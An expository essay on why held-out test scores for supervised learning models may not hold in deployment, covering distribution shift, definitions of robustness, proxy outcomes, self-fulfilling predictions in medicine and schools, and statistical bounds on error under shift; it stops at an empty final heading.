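# Deployment performance in supervised learning: why test results do not guarantee it in new settings, and what an audit must check

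## Basic terms of supervised learning, deployment and robustness

Supervised learning builds a predictive model from examples with known answers. A developer collects past cases, each with inputs (such as a patient's age, temperature and blood results) and an outcome (whether the patient had the disease). A training algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the inputs. The model applies this rule to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Hospitals use such models to flag patients at risk, banks use them to score loan applicants, and mail providers use them to catch spam.

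A model's deployment performance is how well it predicts on the cases it is given in real use. Developers cannot measure this in advance, so they infer it from the model's score on data that they kept out of training. The inference is sound if the cases in use come from the same source as the test cases, but it can fail badly if they do not.

This section illustrates its terms with a hypothetical model that uses a hospital's electronic records to predict whether a patient arriving in the emergency department has pneumonia.

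### From the choice of outcome to use

The developers first decide what to predict. The records contain only indirect evidence of pneumonia, such as a diagnosis code that somebody entered, an X-ray report, or perhaps a prescription for antibiotics, and each of these would give a slightly different outcome Y. The developers also choose the inputs X, such as age, temperature, oxygen level and white cell count. Finally, they choose a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and true outcome. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. A hospital that fears missed cases more than false alarms might assign 10 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm, and a different model may then perform best.

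Developers often derive the outcome automatically from codes in the records, and those codes change. A lecture from MIT on dataset shift gives the example of the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, where the old and new codes do not match one to one. Who is included in the data matters at least as much. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, and those differences would not help detect the disease in real patients. Testing the classifier on a random held-out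 part of those samples would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out samples would have had the same flaw.

The developers then divide the records at random into three parts. The algorithm fits models on the training part, adjusting each one until its average loss on these patients is low. The developers use the validation part to choose among the fitted models, which may differ in type or in their hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training (such as the maximum depth of a decision tree). They don't use the test part until they have chosen one model. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a tutorial from the French computing laboratory LORIA, states that a valid estimate needs data that the developers set aside during the whole procedure, including tuning. If they compare twenty candidates on the test patients, the best result is probably due in part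 to luck with those particular patients, which makes it an overestimate of how well the model performs on others.

The model then goes into use on live, uncleaned records. Its predictions now have consequences that can alter the data. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which extra care keeps flagged patients out of hospital, and a model that predicts readmission then wrongly treats their good outcomes as a sign of low risk.

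### Loss, risk and the held-out test

The number that everyone would like to know is the risk, the average loss over all the cases that the source of the data could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call it the expected error and write it, for a model f and a loss ℓ, as

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

where E stands for the average over the distribution of X and Y. Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distribution. What a developer can compute is the average loss on the n patients in the test part,

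R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the model errs on 80 of 1,000 test patients and each error has a loss of 1, then R̂ is 0.08. This is the held-out test, and the 0.08 is an estimate of R. In the late 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA, tired of grand promises about artificial intelligence, began to fund work on concrete prediction problems with public training data and to judge the results in this way, on unseen data.

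The step from R̂ to R relies on the assumption that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same distribution. A wave of influenza violates this condition. "Independent" means that one case carries no information about the next. A patient with three admissions in the records violates this condition, particularly if two of the admissions are in the training part and one is in the test part. If the i.i.d. assumption holds and the test set had no influence on the model, statisticians can prove how far R̂ is likely to differ from R.

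But R is defined for a particular distribution. The training distribution is the process that produced the development data, and the deployment distribution is the process that produces the patients on whom the model is used. Random splitting makes the test patients resemble the training patients, but it does not make next winter's patients resemble either group.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

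Any difference between the training and the deployment distribution is a distribution shift. The usual classification starts from the fact that one can split the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of pneumonia given the patient's record, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of records among patients with pneumonia, or among those without it.

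In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a retirement community opens near the hospital. More patients are now over eighty, but a patient of a given age, temperature and oxygen level is as likely to have pneumonia as before. The model can still do worse, because it saw few patients over eighty in training and may have fitted them poorly, or because they are harder to diagnose.

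In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia presents as it did before, but more patients have it. They suspect that the true rate is even higher than 5%, because a model trained at the August rate will tend to predict "no pneumonia" in uncertain cases.

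This effect can be large. Suppose a combination of findings is 100 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the findings raise the odds of pneumonia from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. At a prevalence of 5%, they raise the odds from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of about 84%. A model that learned the 9% figure at the lower prevalence will still report it at the higher one, where about 84% of patients with these findings have pneumonia.

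Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation of outcome to input. If the hospital decides to record pneumonia only after an X-ray confirms it, some patients who would have counted as cases last year do not count this year, even though every input field is identical. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Many authors call this "concept drift" instead, and the strict definition, which Dolin and colleagues use, also requires P(X) to stay fixed.

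These categories overlap. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), as the jump from 9% to 84% shows, but the disease still produces the same signs, so P(X | Y) stays the same. A virus that mutates until its typical symptoms change is therefore not a case of label shift, and Dolin and colleagues classify new variants as concept drift. Real changes of setting will often mix all of these. The classification is still useful because the remedies differ. Under label shift, one can estimate the new disease rate from the model's outputs on unlabelled patients and correct for it, as Lipton and colleagues prove under fairly mild further conditions. After a severe concept shift, there may be little to do except collect new outcomes and train again.

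### What it means for a model to be robust

Researchers have used the word "robust" for many different things, from resistance to deliberate attack to stability across hospitals, and often without a definition. In 2023 the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed one that covers the various uses. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, and other later writers have taken it up. It has four parts. The robustness target is the thing that should stay stable. The robustness modifier is the thing that changes. The modifier domain is the set of changes over which somebody claims stability, and the target tolerance is the largest change in the target that still counts as stable. A target is robust to a modifier if no relevant intervention on the modifier, within the domain, changes the target by more than the tolerance. As a formula:

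d( T, T[do(M) = m] ) ≤ α  for every m in D

Here T is the target in its initial state, M the modifier, D the domain, α the tolerance and d a measure of distance. T[do(M) = m] is the value that the target takes when something sets the modifier to m. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. It is needed because the definition concerns the effect of a given change on the target, and other changes may happen at the same time. If the pneumonia model does badly in January, for example, the cause may be winter, or it may be that the laboratory replaced its analyser over Christmas. The definition does not require anyone to make the change, only that the target would remain stable if someone did.

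For the pneumonia model, let T be deployment performance, measured by AUROC: the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Let M be the deployment distribution, and let d be the plain difference between two AUROC values. The model scores 0.88 on patients like those in its training data, and the hospital sets α at 0.03. The domain holds three conditions, with invented results:

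| Condition in the domain | AUROC | Change from 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| January, with more pneumonia (pure label shift) | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| An older patient population | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| A second hospital with other coding habits | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The model is not robust over this domain, because one condition exceeds the tolerance, but it is robust over a domain containing only the first two conditions. A claim that a model is robust is therefore of little use unless it specifies the domain and the tolerance.

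The first row shows zero change in AUROC because AUROC depends only on how the model's outputs are distributed among the sick and among the healthy. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, neither distribution changes under pure label shift. In the same January, however, the model reports 9% for patients whose true risk is 84%. That error may matter little to a hospital that uses the model only to decide whom to examine first, but AUROC is the wrong measure for a hospital that acts on the percentages.

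No model is robust over an unlimited domain. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the images stay the same but every label flips, a model with 92% accuracy drops to 8%, and no one can detect the change from the inputs alone.

Because the formula measures distance without direction, a model whose AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.95 at the second hospital would also fail the test. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt the definition so that only a deterioration counts, and Dolin and colleagues likewise test whether performance has dropped by more than a threshold. The one-sided version seems plainly better for deployment performance. The right tolerance depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh repeat Freiesleben and Grote's point that a model that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than one that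 detects spam.

Robustness targets other than performance include a model's individual predictions and the explanations that accompany them. One can ask whether a prediction stays the same when some input changes, for instance whether a patient's risk score changes when the record lists a different ethnicity. One can also ask whether an explanation stays the same after a small change to the input or the model.

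Hornischer describes a logical difficulty with requiring predictions to be stable within a fixed distance. Suppose a model must give the same answer to any two inputs closer together than some fixed distance, and any realistic input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than that. Then the answer stays the same at every step, so the model gives the same answer to every realistic input. Hornischer suggests either letting the distance vary with the input or making the requirement probabilistic, and finds the second more promising. The difficulty does not directly apply to deployment performance, which is defined by comparing each condition with a single starting point.

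### How robustness differs from generalization and from uncertainty

A model generalizes, in the ordinary i.i.d. sense, if its loss is low on new cases from the training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote call this necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The table shows why it is not sufficient, since a model can score 0.88 on familiar patients and 0.79 elsewhere. Strictly, the formula for robustness does not require generalization either, because a useless model that gives every patient the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 in every hospital and so satisfies it. Generalization is necessary in the sense that stability is worth checking only if there is some performance to keep. A robustness result should therefore always be reported with the starting value.

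Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalization" to mean good performance on data from a different distribution. Freiesleben and Grote object that this phrase doesn't specify which distributions the model should handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The domain specifies those distributions, and the tolerance sets the acceptable drop.

Uncertainty estimates weight each scenario by how likely it is, whereas the definition of robustness treats every scenario in the domain equally. Suppose the hospital puts a probability of 50% on the January condition, 49% on the older population and 1% on a move to the second hospital. The expected drop in AUROC is then about 0.011, well within the tolerance of 0.03, but the model still fails the robustness test because the drop at the second hospital exceeds the tolerance. A physician can use an uncertainty estimate for one patient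 to decide when to disregard the model. For judging a model as a whole, a worst case over a stated list of scenarios is more practical, because probabilities for future hospitals or coding systems are often unavailable. Likelihood still matters, though, since whoever draws up the list has to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to include.

### Testing a fixed model and improving it

Testing robustness means checking whether a finished model meets the standard, without changing the model. The modifier is usually the deployment distribution. Improving robustness means changing how developers build the model so that the next one does better. For this, developers hold a deployment distribution fixed and vary the amount of data, the training algorithm, or the use of augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training cases.

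If the pneumonia model drops to 0.79 at the second hospital, it has failed the test. The developers may then add records from that hospital to the training data or remove the inputs that depend on local coding habits, but either change produces a new model. The old results do not apply to the new model, and the records used to train it can no longer be used to test it.

The two activities also call for different measures, and Ben Braiek and Khomh list several. A robustness score is a given model's accuracy on altered data divided by its accuracy on the original data. Relative robustness is the improved model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the old model's accuracy on the same data. Good relative robustness is easy to mistake for a good robustness score. If a new training method raises accuracy at the second hospital from 70% to 75%, relative robustness is five percentage points. But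 if the new model's accuracy at the first hospital is 90%, it is still fifteen points less accurate at the second.

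## Deciding whether prediction is what the model is for

Testing deployment performance is worthwhile only if people want the model for its predictions. Freiesleben and Grote hold that in supervised learning they normally do, which would make deployment performance the most important robustness target. Their argument has four steps:

1. A training algorithm searches for a model with low prediction error. Nothing in the usual loss function rewards a model for representing the causes of the outcome correctly.
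2. A model's inner structure therefore matters only as far as it helps the model predict.
3. People rely on predictions about the cases they meet in use, and a good test score does not guarantee good predictions once conditions change.
4. Stable performance in use is therefore what matters most, and every audit should check for it.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is the weak point, because an algorithm's objective can differ from its users' purpose. A hospital could train a model to predict pneumonia and then study the model to learn what causes pneumonia. The argument holds if the users want predictions, so an auditor has to establish in each case whether they do.

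### Prediction and explanation in statistics

The argument comes from an older dispute among statisticians. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes, and described two cultures that study it. Statisticians in the "data modeling" culture assume a form for the box's contents, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimate the coefficients and check the fit. Those in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the contents as unknown, look for any rule that predicts the outcome, and judge the rule by its accuracy on new data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and thought this had kept them from working on many interesting problems.

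One of his arguments supports step 2. With 30 candidate inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear equation. Many of these equations typically have an error within 1% of the best one, yet each gives a different account of which inputs are important. Predictive accuracy can't show which account is true, but someone who needs only the predictions doesn't have to know.

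Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, went further and showed that the two goals can call for different models. Explanatory modeling uses data to test a causal theory, while predictive modeling uses data to predict new cases. For squared error, the expected error on a new case is

Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

The first term is noise that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the systematic error that comes from giving the model the wrong form. The last term measures how much the fitted model f̂ would vary from one training sample to another. Suppose the noise is 10. A model with the correct form has no bias, but it has many coefficients to estimate and a variance of 4, so its expected error is 14. A simplified model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an expected error of 13, so it predicts better even though its form is wrong.

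The choice of inputs can differ as well. An explanation of why a wine turned out well might include the barrel, but a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine cannot use it. Shmueli also describes the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films. A leading team tried adding details such as each film's actors and director, which help explain what people like but did not improve the team's best models.

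In a comment printed with Breiman's article, the statistician D. R. Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasting. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

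This limits what Breiman's criterion can establish, but it does not refute step 2, since Cox still wants that understanding because it helps prediction. The theory behind algorithmic modeling relies on the i.i.d. assumption, under which a developer can largely ignore how a model reaches its answers. The model's structure matters more as the setting of use departs further from the data.

### Models that support a scientific conclusion

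Researchers also use prediction scores as evidence about the world. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat such a score as a measurement and argue that it supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. The assumptions of a held-out test are enough to estimate the model's expected error on similar data, but claims about another dataset, a general ability or the limits of prediction require more assumptions.

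They illustrate this with the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology contest held in 2017. A survey had followed more than 4,200 families, many of them poor, for 15 years. Contestants had to predict up to six outcomes when the child was about 15, including school grades, the child's perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers scored 160 submitted models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the training-data average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for job loss.

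The scores are sound because the evaluation used data from a survey wave that was not yet public. But they show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the data plentiful enough and the inputs complete enough for the best model tested to come close to the best possible one. The models were varied, but the data contained 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, which may be too few families for machine learning to find the patterns.

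The inputs were also incomplete. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a follow-up by Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted thanks to a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other outcomes are easier to predict. Another study, which predicted the logarithm of hourly wages for people in their forties, reached 0.53 on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude more narrowly that, with the data usually available, predictions of many life outcomes will beat chance but remain poor, particularly for young and marginalised people.

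For such a project, the scientific conclusion is what should stay stable, and a model's performance is only part of the evidence for it. So the objection narrows the scope of Freiesleben and Grote's argument. Performance still matters, because almost every larger conclusion drawn from a score presupposes that the score holds for new cases of the same kind. An auditor of a model that a school or hospital uses on individuals can usually set the objection aside, unless someone also cites the model as evidence about causes.

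### Recorded outcomes that stand in for something else

A model can predict the recorded outcome very well even when that outcome is a poor measure of what its users care about. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a system that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job. An employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so even an accurate forecast of how long someone will stay does not measure diligence.

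In the best-known case, an American health care algorithm used spending as a proxy for health need. Patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of illness, so a model that predicts spending accurately will give them lower scores. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

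No test against recorded spending would expose this problem, and a better model of spending might make it worse. The same applies to arrest records, which Mukundan and colleagues describe as a product of policing as well as offending. Job performance ratings have a further gap. They exist mainly for people the employer hired, so they can't show how well a model would do on the kinds of applicants the employer used to turn away.

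Choosing a better outcome, such as the number of chronic illnesses instead of spending, works if somebody can measure it. Mukundan and colleagues consider detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs a good case, because the disease has visible signs and specialists can label the images. Deployment performance can then remain the robustness target, but only after the auditor has justified the outcome on other grounds. There may be no adequate record of a quality such as diligence or "potential", and without one I would not expect any amount of performance testing to justify using the model.

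### Accurate predictions and better decisions

Even an accurate prediction of the right outcome may not lead to a better decision. Evidence for this comes from Wisconsin, where the state's Department of Public Instruction launched a Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system gave each student a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of finishing high school on time. According to the department, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had finished on time. The system also rated each student's risk as low, moderate or high for schools to see, and the department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first.

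Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The predictions were good, with about 97% of students in the low-risk group graduating on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk group.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the risk scores had helped students by comparing those just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories. These students are nearly alike, but only those on one side of a cut-off carry the more urgent label. If the label brings effective help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. The researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The data are therefore compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. The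 method measures only the label's effect on students near the cut-off, so it does not show what schools gained from having the scores.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a given school, individual details such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation. Adding those details made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the students selected for help would not have benefited more. This argument assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. If some students respond much better than others, individual data could be more useful. Wisconsin DPI paused the system in October 2023 to explore tools that would meet schools' current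 needs.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so the gain can't be credited to the predictions alone. The paper also describes a pilot study that gave caseworkers a tool for choosing programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so even accurate ones could have done little to help.

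In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) go much further, criticising systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. They examined eight consequential applications and found that the same objections applied to each, including that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. They want developers to have to show that such a system is not harmful.

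Placing the burden there seems reasonable where the stakes are high. Whether to use a system at all also depends on the alternative, which may be a crude eligibility rule or an official's unaided judgement. After New Jersey introduced risk scores for defendants in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the scores' effect from that of wider reforms, but the example is still a reason not to assume that the older procedure was better.

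### A model that becomes more accurate by doing harm

In Wisconsin, accurate predictions may have made little difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk after deployment, because the harm makes its predictions come true.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 cancer patients with radiotherapy. Within the year, 80 of the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive, as do 50 of the 100 with fast-growing tumours. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival chances of 80% and 50% for the two groups. To spare patients with poor prospects a burdensome treatment, the doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance is below 60%. But radiotherapy works particularly well on fast-growing tumours, and without it only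 20 in 100 such patients survive. The table compares this policy with one that uses the same predictions to give the fast-growing group a better treatment. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing (of 100) | Survivors, fast-growing (of 100) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone, before the model | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| No radiotherapy for the fast-growing group | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
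| Better treatment for the fast-growing group | 80 | 80 | 0.50 |

AUROC here is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. Under the harmful policy, 80 of the 100 deaths are in the fast-growing group and 80 of the 100 survivors are in the slow-growing group. The model ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32, so AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. This is higher than before the policy, even though thirty more patients have died. Under the helpful policy, AUROC falls to the level of random guessing, although thirty more patients live. An audit that checked only for a fall in AUROC would therefore pass the harmful use and fail the helpful one.

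Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, is more informative here. The model predicted 50% survival for the fast-growing group, but observed survival is 20% under the harmful policy and 80% under the helpful one. A change in calibration can also have other causes, such as sicker patients. If the developers retrain the model on records from the harmful policy, it will predict 20% and be well calibrated again, and withholding treatment will look justified.

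Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decision-making, because its use has not changed the outcomes. For the model in the example to stay calibrated, 50 patients in the fast-growing group would still have to survive without radiotherapy. "Useless" is a little strong, since sparing patients a treatment that would not have prolonged their lives has some value. Still, the result means that stable performance is not evidence of benefit. Learning whether a model helps requires comparing outcomes with and without it, preferably in a randomized trial.

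Some decisions don't have this difficulty. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of energy companies, which use forecasts of wind and sunshine to plan how much backup power they need. Their plans don't affect the weather, and they know what to do if the wind drops, so a more accurate forecast is very likely to produce a better plan.

### What to write down before testing

An auditor should first record what decision the model serves, who makes it, what the options are, and what would happen without the model. For the pneumonia model, the entry might read: "Nurses use the score to decide which waiting patients a doctor sees first. Without it, they go by order of arrival and their own judgement."

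The next entry is the outcome as the records define it, with the reasons for thinking it represents what the users care about. For example, "pneumonia" is too vague if the records define the outcome as "pneumonia confirmed by X-ray within 48 hours of arrival". The full definition reveals a gap, because patients who never had an X-ray can't count as cases.

The auditor then records whether predictive performance is enough to support the claim the hospital wants to make. It is enough if the hospital claims only that the score ranks patients by risk of pneumonia. If the hospital claims that using the score saves lives, the auditor also needs evidence that seeing high-risk patients sooner improves their survival, and that the patients who now wait longer are not harmed by the delay.

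## What a held-out test proves and which assumption it needs

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data into a training part and a test part as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The guarantee it provides holds for any model, however complicated, and for any distribution of cases. But it extends to performance in use only if the cases met there are also drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data (the i.i.d. assumption).

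### The guarantee for a single test

Let P be the training distribution, which also supplied the test cases, and let Q be the deployment distribution. A fixed model f has a risk R_P(f) on the first and R_Q(f) on the second, and R̂(f) is its average loss on n independent test cases that had no influence on it. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

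Pr( |R̂(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of a misleading result that the developer is willing to accept.
2. Solve for ε, which gives ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, R_P(f) is therefore within ε of the test score.
4. The cases in use have the same distribution as the test cases, so R_Q(f) = R_P(f), and the risk in use is also within ε of the test score.

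Step 4 relies on the "same distribution" assumption to extend the result to deployment. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0136, so the true error is within 1.4 percentage points of the test error with at least 95% probability. For the pneumonia model that was wrong on 8% of 1,000 test patients, the margin is 4.3 points at the same δ. Halving the margin requires four times as many test cases.

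These margins are conservative because the inequality must hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where scores vary most. For an error rate of 8% on 1,000 patients, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points. Neither a sharper formula nor a larger test set makes step 4 more likely to be true.

### Using one test set many times

The guarantee covers one model. If a developer fixes K models in advance and scores them all on the same test set, the chance that at least one score is badly off is up to K times as large. For the margin to hold for all K models at once, the term ln(2/δ) in its formula must become ln(2K/δ). With 10,000 test cases, the margin grows modestly, from 1.4 points for one model to 1.8 for 20 models and 2.3 for 1,000.

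The error can be much larger if the developer uses the scores to design the next model. Take 1,001 models that guess at random on an outcome that half the patients have. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but on 10,000 test cases it will score slightly above or below that by chance. If the developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,001, the vote will be right on about 60% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones. The general bound for this kind of use is weak. Even if the developer learns from each look at the test set only whether the new model beats the best one so far, 1,000 looks can lead to any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, and the margin rises to about 19 points.

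In practice the damage seems to be much smaller. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for predictive modeling contests. Participants scored their models repeatedly on one held-out set for a public ranking, and a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. An auditor should still prefer a fresh test set, but repeated use is probably not the main reason to doubt a test score. The change of distribution in step 4 can do far more harm.

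### A test that picks the wrong model

Suppose two features in the hospital's records each suggest whether a patient has pneumonia. Feature A, a combination of temperature and oxygen level, is right for 90% of patients everywhere. Feature B records whether the nurse at reception ordered a chest X-ray. In the development data, nurses order one mainly when they suspect pneumonia, so B is right for 95% of patients. At the hospital where the model is deployed, nurses order X-rays on a rota unrelated to pneumonia, and B is right for 50%.

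| Model | Accuracy in the development data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 90% | 90% |
| Follow B | 95% | 50% |

On 10,000 held-out cases, the two scores will be close to 90% and 95%, with margins of about 1.5 points, so the developer picks B. With a million cases, the margins shrink to 0.15 points and the developer picks B more confidently. The test has worked correctly, since B is better on the distribution the test cases came from.

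Giving the algorithm both features does not help. Suppose that half the patients have pneumonia and that the two features' errors are independent. The features disagree on 14% of the development cases, and B is right in about 68% of those. The most accurate model possible on the development distribution therefore follows B whenever the two disagree, and so in every case. In use, B will be right in only 10% of the disagreements.

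B is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the development data but not in the setting of use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, analyses a model of the same kind, with one stable feature and one whose reliability depends on the setting. If the shortcut works equally well in all the training data, no one can tell from those data that it is unstable.

Data from a different setting can reveal the problem, depending on how the developer uses them. Suppose model B is right for 87% of patients at a second hospital. If the developer pools equal numbers of cases from both hospitals, B averages 91%, and the developer still prefers it to model A. If the developer instead compares the models by their accuracy at the hospital where each does worst, A has 90% and B has 87%, so the developer picks A.

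### How far the error can move

Some of the guarantee survives if P and Q differ only a little. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E

A fixed model errs on a fixed set of combinations of input and outcome. That set is one event. Its probability under P is the model's error on the development distribution, and its probability under Q is the error in use. It follows that

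|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.02, a model with an error of 8% will have an error of at most 10% in use. In the two-feature example the distance is 0.45, because the only change is that B is right for 50% of patients instead of 95%. The error of "follow B" rises from 5% to 50%, the most the bound allows. The bound also allows the error of "follow A" to rise from 10% to 55%, but it stays at 10%.

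The distance is hard to measure. The events it compares include outcomes, so measuring it requires outcomes from the new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a version of the bound that separates the change in the inputs from the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They point out that even the distance between the input distributions cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples without assumptions about those distributions. For detailed patient records, that distance may well be close to 1, which would make the bound worthless.

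Collecting more development data does not solve this. In a related bound, Tian (2024) adds three terms to the best achievable error: one for learning from a limited sample, one for the change in the inputs, and one for the change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Only the first term shrinks as the development data grow.

Total variation also treats a tiny change in a measurement as a complete change. If a new analyser reports every value 0.01 higher, and no new reading coincides with a possible old one, the distance is 1. In August 2026, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, proved bounds that use the Wasserstein distance W instead. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases of one distribution to turn it into the other, so it would be only about 0.01 for the analyser. For a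 model that minimises the average loss on n development cases, one can rearrange their bound as

loss in use ≤ J + L · W(P, Q) + statistical error

Here J is the lowest expected loss that any available model can reach on the development distribution, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a case changes. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and one part of it has the same form as Hoeffding's margin. The bound holds for any deployment distribution that satisfies the paper's conditions.

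An example from the paper shows that the term L · W(P, Q) cannot be made smaller in general. A developer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss on a case z is |1 − xz|. In the development data z is always 1, so training gives x = 1 and a loss of 0. If z is 3 in deployment, the loss is 2, exactly the distance the data have moved. Li and colleagues compare this with robust satisficing, a method that accepts some extra loss on the development data to reduce sensitivity to change. One setting of the method gives x = 0.4. The loss at z = 3 is then 0.2, but if z stays at 1, the loss is 0.6 instead of 0.

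Li and colleagues' bounds apply only to a loss that changes gradually with the data. A plain error rate does not qualify, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 when a case crosses the model's decision boundary. The distance in the bounds depends on outcomes as well as inputs, so an auditor cannot calculate it from new inputs alone.

A developer might instead train a model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution within some distance of P. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that this can achieve nothing for error rates. The paper considers distributions made by giving extra weight to any cases, up to a set distance from P. The worst of these puts the extra weight on cases that the model gets wrong, so the model with fewer errors in development also has the lower worst-case error. In the two-feature example,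 with a total variation distance of 0.45, the worst-case error is 50% for B and 55% for A, so the developer picks B again.

The opponent has too many possible changes to choose from. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting these changes by making assumptions about their structure. A developer who assumes that only local X-ray practices will change has a reason to prefer A, but that assumption comes from knowing how hospitals work, not from the test data.

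### What unlabelled cases can add

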